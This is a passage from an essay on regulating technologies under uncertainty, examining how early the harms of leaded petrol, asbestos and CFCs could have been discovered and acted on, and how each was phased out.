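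They would also have needed a reason to try. The best one came in 1943, when the doctor Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning. The natural next question was whether smaller amounts did similar damage. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered Byers research money and threatened to sue him when he refused it, and the work stopped. The harm to children was probably not discoverable in 1925, but it probably was by the late 1940s, about thirty years before Needleman's paper.

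### Was the decision of 1926 reasonable?

The first specific warning about leaded petrol came in 1922. Lock-in happened gradually between the late 1920s and the mid-1930s, by which time at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead. Persuasive evidence of harm to the public came only in the 1970s, and effective action began in 1975. The case fits the difficult pattern, in which lock-in comes after the first warning but before the persuasive evidence.

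The committee has a good defence. It had public funding and a well-designed study, and two of its members had been among the critics. It looked for poisoning and found none. Henderson had been badly wrong about the dose, and he had predicted ordinary lead poisoning rather than the subtler harm that occurred. Banning a useful fuel on that evidence might have looked like the kind of false alarm Wildavsky complained about. The committee also said plainly that its answer was provisional.

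Even without a permanent ban, the companies could have kept leaded petrol off the market while somebody did a longer study, as Aub and others had asked. Waiting would have done little harm in January 1926, because sales had already stopped, few motorists depended on the fuel and other cures for knock existed. If the possible harm from selling it was even 20 times the harm from waiting, a 5 per cent chance of it was enough to justify the delay. What people knew in 1925 surely justified putting the chance at least that high, even though nobody could have described the harm correctly.

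The government made the worse mistake afterwards, by treating a provisional answer as final. More studies of adult workers would probably have missed the effect on children. But public scientists who kept measuring lead in air and blood would have seen the levels rise, and they would have been free to follow up Byers's report.

### The phase-out

The United States began removing lead from petrol largely because lead ruins catalytic converters. General Motors planned to use the converters to make the deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency also limited lead in petrol to protect health. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and a three-judge panel threw out the limits as "arbitrary and capricious", but the full appeals court restored them in 1976. It held that the law allowed regulators to act before anyone had proved harm.

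Leaded petrol was entrenched, but its lead content then fell quickly. The average gallon in the United States contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and the limit from January 1986 was 0.1 grams. The country banned the remaining leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and most of Europe followed in 2000.

Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. In the mid-1970s the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, far below Kehoe's danger point of 60 but well above the level of 10 that health officials later adopted. By 1996 the average had fallen to 3.6. Children also took in lead from old paint, water pipes and food cans, and some of the later decline must have come from changes to these.

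## Asbestos: a lung disease seen early and a cancer found decades later

Asbestos is the trade name for several minerals that split into fine, flexible fibres and withstand fire. Manufacturers wove it into cloth, wrapped it round boilers and mixed it into cement and brake linings. Its dust causes asbestosis (lung scarring that gradually leaves people unable to breathe properly), lung cancer and mesothelioma. People learned about these diseases decades apart, so whether they knew early enough to act depends on the disease.

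### Asbestosis

Modern asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. In her report for 1898, Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades with an "easily demonstrated danger to the health of workers". A government doctor had put the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. Other women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910, according to *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's history of the subject for the European Environment Agency. Policymakers received these reports but neither refuted nor acted on them.

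In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for about fourteen years. The man said that ten people were working in the carding room, where machines comb the fibres, when he started there, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government committee on industrial diseases in 1906, and said he had only the man's word for the other deaths.

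Nobody checked the story, although an official could have started with the factory's wage records. If each of the nine had had a one in five chance of dying in those years, the chance of all nine dying would have been about one in two million. Tuberculosis might have spread through the room, so the deaths alone could not have proved dust was to blame, but they would have been a good reason to examine the factory's other workers.

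Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles and described equipment for catching the dust. Murray told the British committee he had heard that factories now took considerable trouble to control dust, making the disease less likely. The committee left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They needed less proof than a government did because turning away a few customers cost them little.

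The British factory department surveyed the asbestos industry in 1910 and 1911 and found no serious hazard. In early 1928 it still knew of only two suspicious deaths, although a doctor in Rochdale, where Turner Brothers had a large asbestos factory, had said in 1924 that he saw 10 to 12 cases a year. Then a worker went into hospital with badly scarred lungs and no sign of tuberculosis or any other known cause, and the department ordered an inquiry by a doctor and an engineer. Their *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) covered 363 workers who had breathed almost pure asbestos dust.

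| Years in asbestos work | Workers examined | With asbestosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 to 9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10 to 14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15 to 19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| All | 363 | 95 | 26% |

(Gee and Greenberg give 66 per cent for the longest-serving group, but in the original report that is the rate for workers aged 40 to 49.)

These results also help explain why the earlier survey found so little. Merewether and Price had picked long-serving workers. Among 775 people in several factories, 62 per cent had worked with asbestos for less than five years and about 5 per cent for fifteen or more. The industry had grown so quickly that most of its workers had not had time to fall ill. In 1910 there must have been even fewer long-serving workers to examine.

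All but one of the people examined in the 1930 study were at work that day, so it missed those who had become too ill to work. Deane had noticed in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who appear to thrive on it. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers still pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party.

Deane had also admitted that she could not practically get reliable death statistics for a single factory in the time she had, so her warning was specific but rested on thin evidence. Stronger evidence did not require advanced methods, however. Merewether and Price relied mostly on work histories and chest examinations, and X-rayed only 133 people. A government that took Murray's patient seriously could have run a similar, smaller study before 1914. Asbestosis was probably discoverable by then, and the proof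 reached Parliament in March 1930, when only about 2,200 people in Britain worked daily in nearly pure asbestos dust. Asbestosis is therefore a counterexample to the dilemma's claim that a technology's harms can't be known until it is widely used.

### The rules of 1931

Merewether and Price expected better dust control to nearly eliminate asbestosis. Manufacturers could enclose their machines, draw the dust away with fans and weave the cloth wet. The chief inspector of factories saw no serious difficulty in ventilating most of the industry, although the textile factories would need to experiment.

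In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations, along with medical checks and compensation. Officials brought only two prosecutions under the regulations up to 1968. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although the 1930 report had noted that contractors employed many people to insulate boilers, pipes and ships. Workers who tore old insulation out of a ship's engine room could breathe as much dust as anyone in a factory.

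### Lung cancer

In 1932 Ronald Tage, a freelance investigator, told Britain's Trades Union Congress about three asbestosis patients from a London factory who also had cancer. Doctors in the United States and Britain published further cases from 1935. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, the German researchers Nordmann and Sorge estimated that about 12 per cent of people with asbestosis might develop lung cancer, and produced lung tumours in mice by making them breathe asbestos. In 1943 the German government made lung cancer with asbestosis an industrial disease that qualified for compensation.

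British and American experts had some reason to hesitate. Cureton (1948) explained in *Squamous Cell Carcinoma Occurring in Asbestosis of the Lung* that reviewers disagreed because there were few asbestos workers and few published post-mortems. Kennaway and Kennaway reported only 75 deaths from asbestosis in England and Wales from 1939 to 1944 in *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung*. Hospitals were also more likely to carry out post-mortems on unusual cases, which could make cancer look more common among asbestosis patients than it was.

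Some evidence never reached the experts. Leroy Gardner, director of the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, found tumours in mice that had breathed asbestos. Schepers (1995), who had Gardner's handwritten notes, dates the finding to 1942. Prospect's *Asbestos* (2025) reports that the manufacturer Johns-Manville funded the laboratory on condition that it controlled publication. Gardner proposed repeating the experiment but died before anyone repeated it, and the result stayed private. It would have strengthened the German evidence, although one mouse experiment would not have settled the argument.

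Turner Brothers looked for lung cancer among its workers three times and found none. The company doctor who did the work admitted he knew nothing about statistics. In 1953 the company asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study the Rochdale factory. He followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in its dusty areas and compared their deaths with those expected from national rates. Thirty-nine had died, against 15.4 expected, including 11 from lung cancer, against 0.8 expected.

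The company's directors tried to stop Doll from publishing, but he published in 1955. Gee and Greenberg report a tenfold increase in lung cancer. Eleven deaths against an expected 0.8 is nearly a fourteenfold increase, but with so few deaths the true figure could have been anywhere from about 7 to 25. Even a sevenfold increase is a very large risk. The British government took another 30 years to compensate workers for lung cancer caused by asbestos, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

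Smoking made the link between asbestos and lung cancer harder to see. Lung cancer was still uncommon in the 1930s, so a cluster of cases among asbestos workers stood out, but by the 1950s smokers in every trade were dying of it. A later American study found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty.

Doctors could also miss the connection because patients had left the industry long before. Owen (1951), in *Carcinoma and Asbestosis of the Lung*, describes a ship's steward of 39 who had been a greengrocer for fifteen years. No one learned that he had spent twelve months in an asbestos factory twenty years earlier until the hospital found asbestos in material from his lungs.

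### Mesothelioma

Mesothelioma was so rare that some pathologists doubted it was a separate cancer and thought the tumours had spread from elsewhere in the body. In 1956 C. A. Sleggs, a doctor in the Northern Cape in South Africa, began to find it in patients with thickened lung linings. Many had come to his hospital from a large asbestos mining area with suspected tuberculosis.

At first the link with asbestos seemed doubtful, because the patients included housewives, cattle herders, an insurance agent and an accountant. Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960), in *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, traced where each patient had lived and worked. The accountant had lived in a mining town until he was seven. Others had played on waste dumps as children or carried asbestos by donkey wagon. Of the 33 patients in the paper, 32 had probably come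 into contact with asbestos. By the end of June 1960 there were 47 patients, 45 with a "possible association" with asbestos.

Many people in a mining district will have been near asbestos whether or not they have cancer, so those proportions alone prove little. Other evidence was more persuasive. Pathologists in Johannesburg had examined about 10,000 lungs over five years and found no cases of this tumour outside the series. Four of the patients had handled asbestos in industry and had apparently never been to the mining district, which made another local cause less likely. Wagner and his colleagues still called their paper preliminary because they had found asbestos-related scarring in only eight patients and had only circumstantial evidence for the others.

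Two larger studies followed. In London, Newhouse and Thompson (1965) examined 76 cases of mesothelioma from hospital records going back to 1917. More than half the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. In the United States, Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (*Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, 1964) followed 632 insulation workers through trade union records, which Selikoff had turned to because a company refused him access to its own. Of the 255 men who died, 45 died of cancer of the lung or its lining, against 6.6 expected, and four died of mesothelioma. Lung cancer deaths were 6.8 times the normal rate, and Selikoff and colleagues calculated that smoking could have raised them to only about 3.4 times that rate, even if every man had smoked heavily.

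By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Probably no one could have known this in 1930. The cancer appears about 40 years after first exposure on average, and most of the industry's growth came after 1900, so few cases could have appeared before the 1940s. Doctors saw some cases in asbestos workers in the 1940s and 1950s. A determined investigator might have found the link about ten years before Wagner, but not in time for the rules of 1931.

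### The latency lacuna

Gee and Greenberg use the term "latency lacuna" for the gap in knowledge that arises when a disease takes decades to appear and working conditions change in the meantime. By the time researchers can measure the danger of one set of conditions, factories have changed them, and managers can reply that the results describe the past. For British workers, the gap looks roughly like this, assuming lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years to appear and mesothelioma takes 40.

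| Starts work | Conditions at the time | Lung cancer appears | Mesothelioma appears | Later change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | No asbestos dust rules | 1945–1950 | About 1965 | Dust rules of 1931 |
| 1932 | Dust rules of 1931 | 1952–1957 | About 1972 | Dust limit of 1969 |
| 1970 | Dust limit of 1969 | 1990–1995 | About 2010 | Full ban of 1999 |

All of Doll's 113 men had started work by 1933, so his study provided little evidence about people who started under the new rules. At a conference in New York in 1964, a study of workers from the regulated parts of the same factory suggested that the special dangers of the job might have gone completely. Few of the newer workers had been there long enough to test this. Murray had made the same mistake in 1906, when reports of cleaner factories reassured him.

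A study with short follow-up can miss a large danger. Suppose 600 men start insulation work at age 30. At the American death rates of the 1950s, fewer than one would be expected to die of lung cancer from ordinary causes over the next ten years. Asbestos would hardly have begun to add to that number, so a researcher who stopped then would probably find no lung cancer deaths. If all 600 were still alive at 50, about 5 would normally die of lung cancer in the following ten years, compared with about 33 at the rate Selikoff and colleagues found.

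Early death totals can even make a dangerous job look healthy. In the first five years of the American study, up to 1947, 28 insulation workers died, fewer than the 39.7 expected, because people who are seriously ill do not usually hold such jobs. Lung cancer deaths were already higher than expected, at six against 0.8, but all six men had first worked with asbestos at least 20 years earlier.

Researchers could have narrowed the gap by studying people who still worked in thick dust, such as insulation workers, instead of workers in the cleanest factories. Julian Peto, who studied asbestos cancers for many years, called the focus on factories a "stupid mistake". Researchers could also have compared workers who breathed different amounts of dust, as Merewether and Price did in 1930, and estimated the danger at lower levels. No study in 1940 could have shown that the 1931 rules prevented cancer,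 and a careful regulator would not have assumed that they did.

### Evidence and the growth of asbestos use

World use of asbestos rose from about 500,000 tons a year in the early 1930s to 2.5 million in the early 1960s. By then, asbestos had more than 3,000 industrial applications. Imports into what is now the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s. South African production peaked in 1977, according to *The Association between the Histological Subtypes of Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure Characteristics*.

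| Disease | First specific warning | Persuasive evidence | Time from that evidence to Europe's import peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898 | 1930 | About 45 years |
| Lung cancer | 1932–1935 | 1943 in Germany, 1955 in Britain | About 20 to 30 years |
| Mesothelioma | 1940s–1950s | 1960–1964 | About 10 to 15 years |

Asbestos became locked in gradually, probably between the 1940s and the 1960s, as shipyards, builders and car makers came to depend on it. The evidence on asbestosis arrived well before this period, and the evidence on mesothelioma arrived near its end. Whether the lung cancer evidence came in time depends on whether the German work should have been enough to act on.

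Even in the 1960s, asbestos was easier to replace than its defenders suggested. *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it could "save more lives than it can possibly endanger" and was often irreplaceable. Asbestos prevented fires and improved brakes, but some American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s. Substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. They spread slowly, partly because asbestos companies formed cartels to hold them back and partly because the price of asbestos did not include the cost of the diseases it caused.

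### What action on asbestosis would have prevented

Asbestosis alone was reason enough to control the dust, and less dust would also have meant fewer cancers. Doll's group had about ten more lung cancer deaths than expected. If the added risk is proportional to the amount of dust a person breathes, halving the dust would have prevented about five of those deaths. Controls on insulation work would have protected many more people, including electricians and plumbers working nearby.

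Dust control would not have prevented every case. There is no known safe level of exposure for the cancers, and a few months of exposure seem enough to cause mesothelioma. Britain's 1969 limit of 2 million fibres per cubic metre took no account of cancer, and Peto later estimated that one worker in ten would still get asbestosis under it. A limit strict enough to make asbestosis rare would have prevented more cases. Gee and Greenberg argue that strict rules would also have made asbestos more expensive and encouraged manufacturers to develop substitutes sooner. That could have protected people whom factory rules would not cover, such as children playing near the mines or teachers in schools built with asbestos.

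Acting on a known harm limits an unknown one only if both have the same cause and the action reduces that cause. Breathing asbestos fibres caused both the lung disease and the cancer, so reducing exposure to prevent the first would also have limited the second. With leaded petrol, rules that kept concentrated tetraethyl lead off workers' skin did not protect children who breathed exhaust fumes.

We have no good estimate of how many lives strict dust control from 1931 would have saved, but a Dutch estimate of the effect of an earlier ban gives some idea of the harm caused by delay. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993 and expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands calculated that a ban in 1965 would have prevented about 34,000 of these cases, though more than 18,000 would still have occurred. Greenpeace was not a neutral party, but the result is plausible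 given how much asbestos Europe used after 1965.

### The bans

British companies began to withdraw blue and brown asbestos voluntarily from the late 1960s, and the government banned both in 1985. White asbestos remained legal until 1999, partly because the industry maintained that it was safe. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded by 1986 that all three types caused cancer. Canada, a major producer, challenged France's 1997 asbestos ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. The European Union gave its members until 2005 to ban asbestos.

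Prospect reports that asbestos still kills at least 5,000 people a year in Britain, about half of them from mesothelioma. World use has fallen to about 1.3 million tonnes a year, mostly in Asia. Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil still produce asbestos.

The United States has taken longer. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a broad ban in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned much of it. In 2024 the agency banned the remaining known uses of white asbestos, the only type that companies were still known to import raw. The rule phases out some of these uses, including chlorine manufacturing, over several years. The Trump administration said in 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, then dropped that plan about three weeks later, as E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* reports.

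Industry groups are challenging the 2024 rule as too strict, while unions and health campaigners say it is too weak. The same appeals court heard both sides on 1 June 2026. *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (Borst, 2026) reports that the judges seemed ready to side with the agency. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA’s Asbestos Case* (2026) reports that they asked the challengers to show that the rule had injured them enough to give them a right to sue.

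## CFCs: a harm nobody suspected until the 1970s

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) consist of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists developed the first ones in the late 1920s because refrigerators ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and a leak could poison people or start a fire. Thomas Midgley, who had earlier put lead into petrol, led the work for General Motors. CFCs do not burn, stay stable when hot and have low toxicity, so unlike leaded petrol, they were safer for users than what they replaced.

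Manufacturers soon found other uses for CFCs. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) lists cleaning solvents, insulating foam and aerosol sprays, and cites an estimate that the US CFC industry was worth $8 billion by the 1960s. By then people had used CFCs for about thirty years with no sign of this harm. Factory doctors and inspectors could not have noticed it, because the damage happens about 30 kilometres up, usually decades after the gas escapes.

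### How a stable gas destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. About 90 per cent of it lies between 10 and 50 kilometres up, mostly in the layer of the atmosphere called the stratosphere. There it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, shared a Nobel prize for working out what CFCs do in the stratosphere. His *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (Rowland, 1995) describes three ways the lower atmosphere gets rid of most gases. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine. Rain washes out gases that dissolve easily. Reactive molecules in the air attack almost any compound in which carbon is bonded to hydrogen. CFCs escape all three, because they are transparent to visible light, hardly dissolve in water and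 contain no hydrogen. This stability, which also made them safe in a kitchen, lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere. Once they rise above most of the ozone, short-wave ultraviolet radiation splits off their chlorine atoms. Very few CFC molecules are that high at any one time, so the average molecule survives for decades.

Each free chlorine atom then goes through a pair of reactions:

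Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) removes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom (O), which might otherwise have formed new ozone. This produces another molecule of ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with another ozone molecule. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, meaning that it speeds up the destruction of ozone without being used up.

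At this height, a chlorine atom is about 1,000 times as likely to react with ozone as with methane. The methane reaction turns the chlorine into hydrogen chloride and interrupts the cycle, but usually only temporarily, because other reactions free the chlorine again. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. In the early 1970s, people were releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

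### Could anyone have found the harm before 1974?

To discover the harm, somebody had to realise that CFCs were building up in the air, know that chlorine destroys ozone catalytically, and connect the two.

The British scientist James Lovelock made the measurements with an extremely sensitive detector for certain gases, which he had invented in the late 1950s. He attached it to a gas chromatograph, a device that separates a mixture into its ingredients. He found CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, in the air near his home in western Ireland, and then in every sample he tested on a 1971 voyage from England to Antarctica. Northern air contained about 70 parts per trillion. The whole atmosphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as anyone had ever made, so hardly any had broken down. Lovelock thought such small traces were harmless.

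Scientists worked out the chemistry while studying things other than CFCs. Around 1970 Paul Crutzen showed how nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone through a cycle of reactions, and others worried about the exhaust of supersonic aircraft. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were interested in volcanoes and in the rockets planned for the space shuttle, identified a similar cycle involving chlorine.

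This chemistry mattered because there was too little CFC-11 in the air to destroy much ozone without it. Ozone makes up about 3 parts in 10 million of the atmosphere, or 300,000 parts per trillion. Each CFC-11 molecule contains three chlorine atoms, so 70 parts per trillion of the gas carries 210 of chlorine. If each chlorine atom destroyed only one ozone molecule, breaking up all the CFC-11 at once would have removed less than 0.1 per cent of the ozone. A chemist in 1960 who realised that CFCs must end up in the stratosphere, but did not think of a catalytic cycle, would have had good reason not to worry about them.

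Rowland raised the missing question in 1973, when he asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for his research on radioactive tracers, to let him study what would eventually happen to CFC-11 in the air. It agreed, provided he moved money from his existing work. Mario Molina, who joined his group that year, chose the problem from several on offer. Neither man had much experience in atmospheric chemistry, and their question was purely scientific at first, but they had a draft paper to send to Crutzen before April 1974.

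The work was cheap and quick, so cost cannot explain why nobody had done it earlier. People lacked a reason to choose this calculation over thousands of others. The harm probably became discoverable between about 1970 and 1973, and somebody discovered it almost immediately. By contrast, people discovered leaded petrol's harm to children about thirty years after they could have.

### Persistence as a warning sign

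Nobody in 1930 could have predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but the manufacturers knew the gases were unusually stable, because they were selling them for that reason. The European Environment Agency points out that any trouble from such persistent gases was bound to last. That could have been a reason for caution even without knowing what the trouble would be.

The figures below use the lifetimes that Willi and colleagues give and assume a steady rate of decay. The last row is HCFC-22, a related gas that breaks down much sooner because it contains hydrogen. The last column compares how much ozone equal weights of the gases destroy.

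| Gas | Average lifetime in the air | Share left after 50 years | Ozone destroyed, with CFC-11 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 52 years | 38% | 1 |
| CFC-12 | 102 years | 61% | 0.86 |
| CFC-115 | 540 years | 91% | 0.26 |
| HCFC-22 | 12 years | 1.5% | 0.03 |

Persistence is a poor guide to how harmful a substance is. CFC-115 lasts ten times as long as CFC-11 but does about a quarter of the damage, and argon never breaks down but is harmless. An official who treated every long-lived substance as dangerous would have raised many false alarms, and in 1930 would have left families with refrigerators that used ammonia. People remember persistent chemicals such as PCBs and PFAS because they proved harmful, so these examples support the agency's suggestion less than they seem to.

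Persistence is a better guide to how much damage a mistake would do than to how likely harm is. Because it increases the loss from failing to act, it can justify a cheap measure on weak evidence. For CFCs, governments could have funded regular air sampling once Lovelock's detector existed, and they could have discouraged uses that release the gas immediately. In 1976 aerosol products accounted for about 58 per cent of CFC sales. A rule that long-lived gases be used in sealed equipment and not in hair spray would have required no theory about ozone, but it might still have looked fussy in 1955, when nobody could say what it was meant to prevent.

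### From a theory to a treaty

Molina and Rowland published their warning in June 1974, and at first hardly anyone reacted. Later that year, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, they called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorants and hair sprays. Some consumers began boycotting aerosols. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, made its first global statement on the risks in 1975 (WMO, 2025). That year, climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs were also powerful greenhouse gases.

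Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but scientists could still test the theory. Rowland and Molina had calculated how the amount of CFC-11 should fall with height, and in 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The samples matched the calculation very well. They did not rule out an unknown process that was also removing CFCs lower down, which would have shortened the time CFCs lasted in the atmosphere. That doubt faded as scientists tracked CFC-11 over the following years. Northern air contained 170 parts per trillion in 1979 and 250 in 1987, as one would expect if no important process was removing the gas lower down.

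The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries banned most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s. Russell Peterson, who chaired President Ford's Council on Environmental Quality and had worked at DuPont for 26 years, said in 1976, "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty." Robert Kehoe had persuaded the government to take the opposite view of lead fifty years earlier. Most other countries did not adopt similar bans, and growth in other uses of CFCs cancelled out the reductions from the bans.

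In March 1985, 27 countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for protecting the ozone layer. Two months later Joe Farman and two colleagues from the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from their station at Halley Bay. In the 1960s, ozone there in October, the Antarctic spring, had averaged between 300 and 320 Dobson units, the standard unit for the amount of ozone overhead. By 1984 it had dropped below 200. Satellite data soon showed that the loss covered the whole region.

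Rowland calls this "the greatest surprise" of the story. Scientists had not expected noticeable losses until the middle of the twenty-first century. They had not allowed for the clouds that form in the extremely cold air over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and weather agency, explains that a ring of winter winds called the polar vortex holds this air in place, and that reactions on the cloud particles allow chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone. Molina and Rowland had correctly predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but nobody had predicted a hole.

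Farman's team found the Antarctic ozone hole because British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, long before anyone suspected CFCs. They used an instrument Gordon Dobson had designed in the 1920s. This is good evidence for the value of long-term monitoring, since researchers who looked only where the theory predicted ozone loss might have missed the largest loss.

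In 1987, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required cuts in the production and use of CFCs. Governments later strengthened it several times, until it required a complete phase-out and covered many more chemicals.

### What action from 1975 would have achieved

Willi and colleagues calculated what would have happened if governments had responded to the first warnings at once with feasible substitutes. Their main assumptions were:

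- Manufacturers stop using 97 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 in aerosols in 1975.
- They replace CFCs in almost all open-cell foam, such as cushions, and in half of closed-cell foam, such as insulation.
- HCFC-22 replaces a fifth of the CFC-12 in refrigeration and air conditioning from 1980.
- Better servicing and recycling cut the remaining production of the main CFCs by a quarter.
- Developing countries, which accounted for less than 5 per cent of use, switch at the same time as rich ones.

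All other uses continue until the Montreal Protocol ends them. The researchers then estimated how quickly the gases would escape, since a spray can empties within a year but foam leaks for decades. They also estimated how much chlorine and bromine would reach the stratosphere.

| Outcome | Difference from what happened |
|---|---|
| Peak chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes | About 20% lower |
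| Peak chlorine and bromine over the poles | About 30% lower |
| Return to 1980 levels over the middle latitudes | About 20 years earlier |
| End of the Antarctic ozone hole | About 25 years earlier |
| Greenhouse gas emissions, 1975–2000 | Lower by the equivalent of 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide |

The 85 billion tonnes equal about 16 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions over the same years. But at its peak, the extra heating would have been only 0.12 watts per square metre lower, about 3 per cent of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Willi and colleagues accept that this would not have changed global warming much.

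Willi and colleagues conclude that the 1974 warning came too late to prevent the ozone hole, though acting on it then would have made the hole smaller and shallower. Their scenario does not quite prove this, because it leaves most refrigerators running on CFCs, but nobody could realistically have shut those down in 1975.

Some of the assumptions are generous. North America did not remove CFCs from most aerosols until 1978, and German manufacturers announced the improved insulating foam only in 1989. These objections probably make little difference to the ozone results, which depend mainly on CFC-11 and CFC-12, because the largest use of both was in aerosols. The North American bans show that removing CFCs from aerosols was feasible.

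Willi and colleagues add that they "are not arguing that the path taken was unreasonable". In the 1970s not all scientists accepted the theory, the predicted losses were uncertain and decades away, and nobody could estimate the cost of replacing CFCs without knowing what would replace them. This is a fair defence of the delay over refrigeration, where people needed the product and had no tested substitute ready, but a weaker one of the governments that went on allowing CFCs in deodorant after North America had shown how to do without them. Replacing a propellant was cheap, so even a small chance that the theory was right justified the change.

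### Why a large industry could change

By the time of the first warning, CFCs already showed many signs of lock-in, and whole industries depended on them. The first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, therefore holds better here than it does for lead or asbestosis. The second half, that an entrenched technology is hard to control, holds much less well. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Montreal Protocol, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. This is not what Parson's account would lead one to expect, since he thinks societies will control newly identified mechanisms of harm badly.

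One reason is that CFCs were always easier to replace in some uses than in others. Their largest use, in spray cans, was the easiest to replace because other propellants also worked. In other uses, customers wanted cold food or clean circuit boards and did not care which chemical provided them. CFC manufacturers could also make the replacements, many of which were close chemical relatives of CFCs, so the treaty created a market for new products they could sell.

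Substitutes also appeared quickly once companies knew they would need them. In January 1988, after a year of research, Bell Laboratories and AT&T announced a cleaning fluid based on plant compounds that could replace half the use of one CFC within a year. That May, American food packers agreed to stop using CFC-12 within a year. Chemists had developed and tested HFC-134a, later a common refrigerant, in the 1970s, but nobody produced it commercially until after the treaty. A regulator who asked in 1980 whether a substitute was on the market would have got a misleading answer, because few companies had any reason to sell one while CFCs were legal and cheap.

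The HCFCs that first replaced CFCs still destroy some ozone, and the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that followed them are strong greenhouse gases, so governments added limits on HFCs to the treaty in 2016. The treaty was corrigible in Collingridge's sense, since its members could change the rules as they learned more.

### A slow recovery

Replacing CFCs took a decade or two, but the gases already in the air will take much longer to disappear. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 international assessment, which found that if countries keep to current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report for release at the end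 of 2026.

Weather can hide the trend from year to year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. NOAA ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. NOAA's scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century, and one of them estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine were still at their 2000 levels.

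In models of a world without any treaty, ozone becomes severely depleted worldwide by the middle of this century. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that full compliance with the Montreal Protocol would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer and about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone.

A gap in the treaty could slow the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that exemption. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to ten years. Finding such leaks requires regular air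 samples from many places, but large parts of the world have few monitoring stations. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the treaty's members discussed building more, mainly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

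## Social media: early concern and disputed evidence

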